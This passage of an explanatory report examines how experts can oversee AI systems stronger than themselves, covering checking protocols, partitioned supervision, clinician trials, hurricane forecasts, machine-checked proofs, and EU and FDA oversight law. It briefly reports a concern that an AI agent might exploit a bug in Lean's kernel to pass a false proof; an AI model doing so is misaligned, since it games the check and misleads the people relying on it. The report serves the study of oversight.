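The person rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check. She multiplies these probabilities together for the checks it has passed, and accepts the claim once the product is no greater than the risk of false acceptance she is willing to take, such as 5%. The risk stays within this limit however cleverly the AI answers, provided that *f* and *c* remain correct for every check, whatever the AI has said earlier.

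Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each draw has a 1% chance of picking it. An organiser who does 90% of the checks correctly would need more than 300 checks, all passed, to keep the risk of missing the broken requirement below 5%. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them.

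More checks also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the organiser does each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI always supplies the right records, the theory guarantees only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that a true claim passes all ten checks. Splitting a review into small steps therefore helps only if the steps are much easier than the full review. In one numerical example, five small checks of a calculation met the targets for both kinds of error, while a single full check missed one of them. But this result depended on assumed figures for mental effort, and when Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of the full check, that check also met both targets.

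Medicine rarely has a complete list of requirements for a diagnosis, but a laboratory test can serve the same purpose. Suppose an antibody test is positive in 60% of people with lupus and 5% of similar people without it. If the laboratory makes no mistakes, *f* is 5%, and requiring one positive result keeps false acceptance at 5%. But the test would also be negative for 40% of correct lupus diagnoses, so after a negative result the physician should order more tests rather than conclude that the AI was wrong. A second antibody test adds less than its own specificity suggests if the same people tend to have false positives on both. If the AI proposed lupus for many patients who didn't have it, a fair number would still test positive.

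Nobody has tested the protocol with people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered difficult science questions and the weaker Haiku 4.5 questioned it, 93.5% of the answers Haiku accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and only 25% of its right ones. One possible reason is that Haiku knew too little about the harder subjects to ask useful questions.

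### Ruling out one specialty at a time

Because experts specialize in narrow fields, a cardiologist may have no idea what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a hospital could estimate an AI's accuracy from many such partial answers, without anyone making the full diagnosis.

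Suppose the AI assigns each patient to one of *K* specialties, exactly one of which is right. For each patient, the hospital picks one of *K* specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to her field. If she says yes, the hospital knows the right specialty. If she says no, it knows one specialty is wrong, and each wrong specialty was equally likely to be the one she ruled out.

Let *A* be the AI's accuracy. Among patients for whom the specialist ruled out an answer, let *q* be the fraction for whom the AI gives that answer.

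- When the AI is right, it never gives the ruled-out answer, because that answer is wrong.
- When the AI is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − *A* of cases, it has given one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers. The specialist has ruled out that particular one with probability 1/(*K* − 1).

So *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and rearranging gives:

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

Suppose there are ten specialties and the AI gives the ruled-out answer 2% of the time. The specialists would catch only one error in nine, so the AI's true error rate must be about 9 × 2%, or 18%, which makes its estimated accuracy 82%.

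This multiplication also magnifies chance variation. Among 1,000 patients, the estimate of 82% would rest on 20 caught errors, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. With 1,000 full diagnoses, the margin would be between two and three points. By Yin and colleagues' formula, the hospital would need nearly 11 ruled-out answers to learn as much as it would from one full diagnosis. It can reduce this number by also using the cases in which a specialist said yes, and Yin and colleagues derive how best to weight the two kinds of answer.

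#### What goes wrong if the draw is uneven

The formula assumes that the hospital chooses the specialist at random. A hospital would be tempted to ask whoever seems most relevant, often the specialist whose field the AI had named. The ruled-out answer would then match the AI's wrong answers far more than one time in nine. If the hospital asked only specialists who were free, and most of them came from fields nobody would suspect, the two would match less than one time in nine. The table shows the formula's results for an AI whose true accuracy is 82%.

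| How often the ruled-out answer matches the AI's answer when the AI is wrong | *q* | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 18 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 time in 9 (even draw) | 2% | 82% |
| 1 time in 3 | 6% | 46% |
| Always | 18% | −62% |

An impossible result such as −62% would at least alert the hospital. An estimate of 91% would not.

Specialists' mistakes distort the estimate too. Suppose they wrongly reject one in ten of the diseases that belong to their field. In each of those cases, the hospital would record an error if the AI had correctly named the field. With ten specialties, the estimate would fall from 82% to about 74%, assuming that the AI is as accurate on those patients as on others. Overlapping fields cause a similar problem. If the woman with chest pain has lupus that has inflamed the tissue around her heart, a cardiologist and a rheumatologist could each reasonably say that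 her disease belongs to their field. Yin and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point to other research on mistaken and biased labels.

The experiments did not involve real specialists. Instead, a computer generated the ruled-out answers from sets of questions with known answers. In one test, a model sorted the abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. The ruled-out answers gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. A test with company reports from 16 industries was much less precise. On a small set of reports, the estimate was 10.8% from ruled-out answers and 19.4% from ordinary labels. On a larger set, the estimates were 26.6% and 21.7%.

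Even with perfect specialists, the method measures only whether the AI picks the right specialty. An AI that sent every patient to the right department would score 100%, even if it often named the wrong disease.

### Tests with clinicians as judges

No published experiment seems to have had clinicians judge a debate between AI systems about a patient. In the closest tests, clinicians received an answer and either had something to check it against or were asked to improve it.

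*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a test with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. They answered questions alone, then saw answers from a system called CORA with the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Citations let a physician check whether a source supports the answer, which is a limited form of decomposition. But the test did not measure how physicians did when they saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the sources may have contributed little.

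A physician who edits an AI's answer has to act as the critic herself. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors reviewed 144 answers that a language model had drafted for patients and changed only 34. They said they often left an answer alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have advised something else. Most of the 80 individual edits removed or replaced text, and only 14 added anything.

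OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tested whether physicians could improve a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the benchmark's 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,000 scoring criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Physicians who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, while physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians'.

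This suggests that physicians had much less to add to the newer answers, though it doesn't by itself prove that they had nothing to add. OpenAI notes that physicians don't normally write long chat replies, and a scoring system that rewards completeness may penalise a physician who shortens an answer to make it readable. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, including its own, though it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

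#### Models that judge clinical text

Hospitals may want a model to check AI output because clinicians can't read all of it. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes PrecepTron, which learns from a handful of scored examples per task to grade clinical reasoning as a particular panel of physicians would. Its developers used 9,217 scores from 11 physicians to build and test it. Such a grader can apply the panel's judgment to far more cases, but it will also repeat the panel's mistakes.

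AI judges are also very bad at noticing omissions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) tested eight designs of AI judge on altered clinical notes. The judges detected added or changed facts well, but could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed, such as the instruction to seek emergency care if the patient's chest pain returned. In the lupus case, a critic with this weakness might question a symptom that the AI had invented but not notice that it had left out hydralazine. Splitting the review into fixed questions, such as "Which drugs does she take?", would help because the physician would look for the missing fact herself.

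### Why images are harder

All these methods turn a hard judgment into easier ones. In the lupus case, the easier judgments concern dates, drugs and test results, which a physician can look up. A radiologist can also break down the reading of a mammogram by asking whether a mass has irregular edges or whether an area has changed since the last screen. Comparing the image with an older one is a useful check, and the Scottish readers often relied on it when they dismissed the AI's flags. But deciding whether an edge is irregular takes the same skill at reading images as deciding whether the mass is cancer. A radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot can't answer any of the smaller questions either.

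Debate has the same limit. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018 and illustrated it with images. According to Elasky and colleagues, the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify an image more accurately. Revealing information doesn't help a radiologist who can't recognise a tumour when she looks straight at it. She could read one model's argument that the texture of the tissue is abnormal and another's that it is normal, with no record to consult. She might then choose the more fluent argument, whether or not it matches the image.

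Partitioned supervision doesn't help when the only question in a screening programme is whether a woman has cancer. With two possible answers, ruling one out is the same as giving the other, so the radiologist would still have to make the judgment she finds difficult. The method could work for an image with many possible diagnoses, if specialists can tell when their own diseases are absent.

The checking protocol transfers best to experts' work because a check can go beyond the original image. Ultrasound scans and tissue stains give experts new evidence from the patient that arguing about the original image can't provide.

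## How do experts outside medicine supervise stronger systems?

Hurricane forecasters and mathematicians now work with AI systems that outperform them, and they can supervise those systems in ways that radiologists can't. A forecaster who disagrees with an AI finds out within five days which of them was right, while a radiologist who disagrees with one about a mammogram may wait years. A mathematician can have a computer check every step of an AI's proof.

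### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest winds at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center scores the forecast positions by their track error, which is the distance between the forecast position and the position on the "best track" that the Center reconstructs after the storm from all the available data.

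The Center therefore supplies the reference standard against which its own forecasters are judged. This matters less than it would in a diagnostic study, because satellites and aircraft observe where the storm goes. The best track smooths out small wobbles and can be five to ten miles or more from the storm's observed position. The official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were off by much more, 162 nautical miles on average.

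Google DeepMind's AI model joined the comparison in 2025. In the Atlantic, it was slightly more accurate than the official track forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate from two to five days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through 6 September 2026, the model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead.

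These scores rest on fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests. The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same error. Even so, forecasters get a usable record of a new model within a season or two.

#### Blending forecasts instead of choosing one

Unlike a radiologist deciding on a recall, a forecaster can compromise by drawing a track between two predictions. Some of the Center's tools do this automatically, the simplest by averaging several models. A more complex tool, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual errors. The Center added DeepMind's model to some of these tools in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report.

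A specialist then decides which models best capture the current storm. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations division, told AFP that individual models can swing wildly from one run to the next. He also said that specialists, unlike an algorithm, use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. The same kind of private information helps a doctor who has read the patient's notes.

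The best weight for the less accurate forecast depends on how closely the two forecasts' errors are correlated. Suppose DeepMind's typical error is 70 miles and the official forecast's is 100, and neither errs consistently in one direction. If the errors were uncorrelated, the best blend would give the official forecast a weight of about a third, and the typical error would fall to 57 miles. If their correlation were 0.7, the official forecast would add nothing. The true correlation is probably high, since the forecasters have often seen DeepMind's prediction. The Center can calculate it from its records.

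Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first had Hurricane Isaias heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had it heading for the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, in early October 2026, so a forecaster who had dismissed DeepMind's track would have known within days that she was wrong.

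#### Why the official forecast is less accurate than the model

The official forecasters had larger track errors than DeepMind's model alone, even though they could use its output. Many of the doctors in earlier experiments also did worse than the AI they could consult, but the forecasters give up some accuracy on purpose. Officials who order an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later, so the Center changes its forecasts gradually and waits to see whether a shift in the models is a real trend.

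Local 10 gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its predictions jumped back and forth before they settled on an eastward shift. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner. Software could also make the forecast steadier by averaging the model's successive runs, so steadiness alone doesn't require a human forecaster.

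The Center also scores wind strength separately from track, which can show that a model is good at only one of them. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast on wind strength in 2026. A newer AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks well in 2025, but its predictions of wind strength were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms.

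### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof if they write out every step in a language called Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. This takes no mathematical insight, so the kernel can check proofs it couldn't have found.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such languages by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

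On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second without a break would need more than six months to get through it. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

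1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Only the first check requires someone to understand the mathematics, and it concerns a short statement instead of 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, since a proof with other axioms might have assumed what it was supposed to prove.

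#### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that this statement is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

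People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote "*n* = 4" instead of "*n* is 3 or more", Lean would correctly accept a proof of the case that Fermat settled in the seventeenth century.

Xena describes a real case of code that proves less than the paper does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

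Some statements are also long. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

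#### Who checks the checker?

A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, since two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. Breitner also supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that risks remain because the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and because the software that turns con-leche into a running program could have faults. To guard against those faults, Breitner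 used AI to produce a second version in another programming language.

The Lean checkers give mathematicians stronger protection than the five Stanford models provided, which missed some of the same faint bleeds as the software they monitored. The checkers apply exact rules, so difficult ideas don't make a flawed proof more likely to pass.

### Physics problems with wrong answers in the key

Most calculations in theoretical physics have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so physicists compare an AI's answer with their own. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) does this for 50 unpublished research problems, automatically marking only the final answers. According to its summary, quoted in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026), a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems, for under $3 each on average.

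Astra's score was lower at first, at nearly 90% when the set was complete, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. According to Huxiu's *AI加速进入理论物理* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers then showed Astra the human solutions, and it still labelled some of them wrong. After that, several of the physicists who had set the problems found small errors in their own calculations. These corrections presumably account for most of the difference between the two scores, which is four or five problems.

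If the reference solutions are wrong for a share *r* of the problems, a system that makes no mistakes will score only 1 − *r*. With four wrong solutions out of 50, it would score 92%, and it could do better only by repeating the humans' mistakes. As models approach that limit, more of their remaining "errors" come from mistakes in the reference solutions.

Older physics benchmarks had the same fault on a larger scale. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reports that experts reviewed six of them and repaired or removed flawed questions. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong contained physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). But rechecking only the answers marked wrong can't lower a score, so a fair audit would also recheck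 some marked right.

The physicists could settle the dispute by going back through their calculations to find the faulty step. When a panel of doctors disagrees with an AI about a patient, they often have no such step to recheck.

### What Go and chess add

Researchers have found simple strategies that beat some Go programs, even though Go programs have been far stronger than the best human players for years. A strong human player would recognize these strategies and counter them, but the programs failed to counter them. People who learned the strategies could win without a computer's help. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still make gross errors.

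Ordinary games had not revealed the weakness, because ordinary opponents don't play that way. Random hospital audits have the same limitation, since they measure errors only on the kinds of patient the hospital usually sees. But a gross error is the easiest kind for a weaker expert to recognise and correct.

A chess study suggests that experts can learn from a stronger system. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that guided its moves, then kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, and all four did better on new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves.

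The study had only four players, and practice may explain some of their improvement. It also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so it shows that the grandmasters came closer to the program's judgment but doesn't show whether they could tell when it was wrong. Still, an expert who understands why a system prefers a move has more basis for judging it than one who sees only the move. A radiologist could learn from a mammography system in the same way only if she could see the signs it uses.

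### How medicine compares

Hurricane forecasters can't verify a forecast before officials act on it, but they soon have enough results to know how far to trust each model. Mathematicians can verify each proof before anyone relies on it, so the AI's track record hardly matters. Pathologists can do the same when a stain can settle the question. Radiologists who clear a woman despite an AI's flag can't verify that decision unless they order another test, and they don't soon get enough results to know how far to trust the AI.

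| Field | When the expert learns whether the system was right | Independent check on a single answer | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Weeks after a recall, up to three years after a clearance | Further tests for women recalled, usually none for women cleared | A cancer found late, or needless tests and worry |
| Pathology | Often within a day for tumour cells, years for a prognosis | A stain or genetic test for some questions, none for a prognosis | Wrong or missing treatment |
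| Hurricane tracks | Within five days | Other models and live observations, but no certainty until the storm arrives | Deaths, or a needless evacuation |
| Machine-checked proof | Hours to days | Several separate checkers, plus people who read the statement | Wasted research, usually reversible |
| Physics calculations | When someone redoes the calculation | A second calculation | Wasted research, usually reversible |
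| Go and chess | By the end of the game | Analysis by another program | A lost game |

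## What does the law ask of the supervising expert, and should that step be removed?

European and American law both rely on clinicians to question an AI system's output, even when they cannot tell whether it is right. In Europe, makers of high-risk AI will have to design it so that people can oversee it. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

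### What Article 14 requires in Europe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
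- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

A radiologist can easily override a flag on a mammogram, but Article 14 doesn't specify when she should. Interpreting the flag correctly is much harder if she can't see what in the image triggered it.

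The duty concerning automation bias is also hard to enforce. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on makers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A maker can put a warning in the manual, but a regulator can't easily check whether a tired radiologist is keeping it in mind. Awareness may not be enough. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically but still accepted planted errors. A regulator could learn more by testing how many planted errors clinicians catch.

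Article 14 explicitly requires people to approve every output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. On this reading, regular audits and a way to stop the system might be enough for some medical tasks. Other rules can still require human readers, as they do in German breast screening.

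### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

Most medical AI counts as high-risk because European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group of devices, which makers may certify themselves, might fall outside this category.

Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Makers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

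Even after August 2028, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some that public hospitals use, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Updating the mammography software Transpara from version 1.7 to 2.1 changed how many cancers received its top score, but it isn't obvious whether a regulator would call that a significant change in design.

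Lawmakers could also narrow Article 14 before it takes effect. The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where makers can skip some requirements because device law already gives equal protection. Article 14 is among the requirements the Commission may limit. A separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would leave the AI Act only a limited role in medical devices.

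The industry body MedTech Europe wanted makers to follow device law alone, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Gilbert, who researches these questions with lawyers aligned with the industry, told Medical Device Network that the oversight requirements of Article 14 are "completely needed" for medical devices. The Parliament's health committee has taken its position on the reform (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

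The law already requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendment they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The American test

American law exempts some decision software from device regulation. The FDA explained how it interprets the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but not binding. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to be exempt:

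1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require evidence before the maker sells it. Mammography software fails the first condition, as do EchoNext, which finds heart disease from electrocardiograms, and EAGLE, which infers lung cancer mutations from slides. The FDA would regulate them as devices no matter how good their explanations were.

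The fourth condition matters most for software that works from written records. The FDA recommends that the software base its advice on information whose meaning the clinician can understand for herself. Suppose a system predicts heart failure from a pattern it found in thousands of ordinary blood results, and no cardiologist knows why the pattern matters. A cardiologist could read every number the system used and still be unable to judge its prediction. The system would fail the fourth condition even if its predictions were excellent.

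In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. It would enforce them if the software also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. It would also enforce them if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to review the basis for the prediction.

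Another example covers software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review and finalise. A language model that beats most doctors on written cases could therefore reach clinics without FDA review if it met the other conditions. Patients would then depend heavily on a doctor who may be worse at diagnosis than the model.

The exemption depends on what the maker intends and provides, not on whether doctors actually review the advice. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who could read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning still gave its diagnosis in 30% of the cases where it was wrong. The FDA does discuss automation bias, and says it increases when a decision is urgent. The pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown supports this only in part. Participants did not abandon correct answers more often under the countdown, but when they did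 abandon them, their errors were larger.

Developers have had trouble with the fourth condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require disclosures that were virtually impossible to make, and that developers did not know how much they could withhold as trade secrets. The current guidance recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the test results, and a note of anything missing from the patient's record. A doctor could learn from this whether anyone had tested the system on patients like hers, but she would still have to work out whether it was right about her own patient.

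### Blame for following the AI and for overriding it

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient. If she overrides it and the AI turns out to be right, the patient is harmed and she may be liable for the delay.

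Wrongly accepting an AI's flag is unlikely to carry the same legal risk as wrongly dismissing one. A patient whose biopsy finds nothing may simply be relieved, but a patient whose cancer the doctor dismissed has a record of the AI's flag. Doctors therefore have a reason to protect themselves by accepting flags they believe are wrong. In screening, this could lead to many unnecessary recalls. In the NHS arbitration study, accepting every flag from the first reader or the AI would have meant recalling nearly four times as many healthy women.

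Patients also seem to judge the two kinds of disagreement differently. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had been screened for lung cancer with a CT scan. Each read a report that described a small nodule and recommended either another CT scan in six months or a more detailed scan immediately. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan and whether it agreed with the radiologist. The table's last column is calculated from the published counts.

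| AI's advice | Radiologist's advice | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Participants who chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Wait | 4.57 | 37% |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 37% |
| Scan now | Wait | 4.01 | 52% |
| Wait | Scan now | 4.63 | 64% |

When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, participants judged her more harshly and also rated her lower as a doctor (6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups). Recommending more testing than the AI did not count against her, and the AI's support did not significantly help her.

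People who generally prefer more medical care, about 40% of the sample, disagreed most with the radiologist who discounted the AI's warning. Those who prefer less care did not agree with her significantly more than people in the middle did.

When choosing a scan, participants gave weight to warnings from both the AI and the radiologist, but more to the radiologist's. A warning from the AI alone raised the share who wanted the immediate scan by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 28 for a warning from the radiologist alone.

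The patients were imaginary and never learned whether the nodule was cancer, so the experiment can't show whom a jury would blame after a death. It does suggest that a radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm may lose her patient's confidence. She might keep more of it by explaining why she disagreed with the AI, and Madanay and colleagues recommend testing this.

### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

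Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that having a clinician approve each output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. This approach relies on doctors who are already short of time to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of a system whose workings they can't see. It also covers very different tools. The FDA and European regulators assess diagnostic software for radiology, but many hospitals use risk scores they developed themselves, and primary care doctors use general-purpose language models. For those risk scores and language models, the doctor may be the first person to check whether the output is safe for patients.

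The law professor W. Nicholson Price II makes a similar criticism, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. His example is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings. Comparing hospitals exposed the problem, which a doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of discovering. Price adds that small or poorly funded hospitals can't afford to test AI themselves, so they depend most on their clinicians to catch its mistakes, and those clinicians often have the least time.

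In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, so that places with few specialists can use them, and to have experts audit random samples of their output.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, defends human judgment only under four conditions. Clinicians must understand the system, have enough time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able to intervene in practice. Van de Sande and his co-authors want hospitals to meet these conditions from the day they buy a system until they retire it, rather than rely on individual vigilance.

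A hospital can use this list to find weak points. A radiologist who spends 20 seconds on a mammogram has little time to investigate a flag. The NHS panels lacked some knowledge because they did not see the AI's scores. A doctor who may overrule the AI but expects a lawsuit if she is wrong has less authority in practice than in her job description.

But an expert could meet all four conditions and still make the results worse, by overturning too many correct answers for each error she corrects. The NHS panels had practised on labelled cases and had the final say, yet they rejected correct flags on cancers that were found later about as often as they rejected false alarms. They may have needed evidence from outside the image, such as a further scan. A hospital could treat access to such a test as part of the ability to intervene, and it may be the most important part when a system detects what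 people can't see.

### Systems that already act without a check

Regulators already let a few systems act without a clinician reviewing each case. Diabetic eye screening software can decide from retinal photographs whether a patient needs to see a specialist. In Europe, software can report some chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Utah has allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions.

All three tasks are narrow, and people still handle the cases outside them. The tasks differ in what happens after a mistake. A specialist who sees the patient can correct a false alarm from the eye software, but if the software misses the disease, nobody looks again until the next screening. Wrongly reporting a chest X-ray as normal is riskier, because many of these patients have no next screening. For a prescription renewal, a doctor has already chosen the drug, but the patient's kidney function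 or other medicines may have changed. Neither software nor a doctor would detect such a change from an outdated record alone.

### The argument for removing the check

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and argue that a doctor who corrects such a system will probably make it worse.

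Much of their case rests on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with a superior AI did worse than the AI alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI outperformed neither the AI alone nor the better of the two working alone. They blame deskilling and people's distrust of algorithms. Distrust appeared in about three quarters of the studies on the subject and was strongest among highly trained experts. The evidence for deskilling from colonoscopy is less settled than they suggest.

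Removing the check also saves time, which sometimes benefits patients directly. In a 2023 trial that the essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it as usual. The AI could adjust the dose without waiting for the next appointment, so it did not need to judge doses better than a physician to achieve this.

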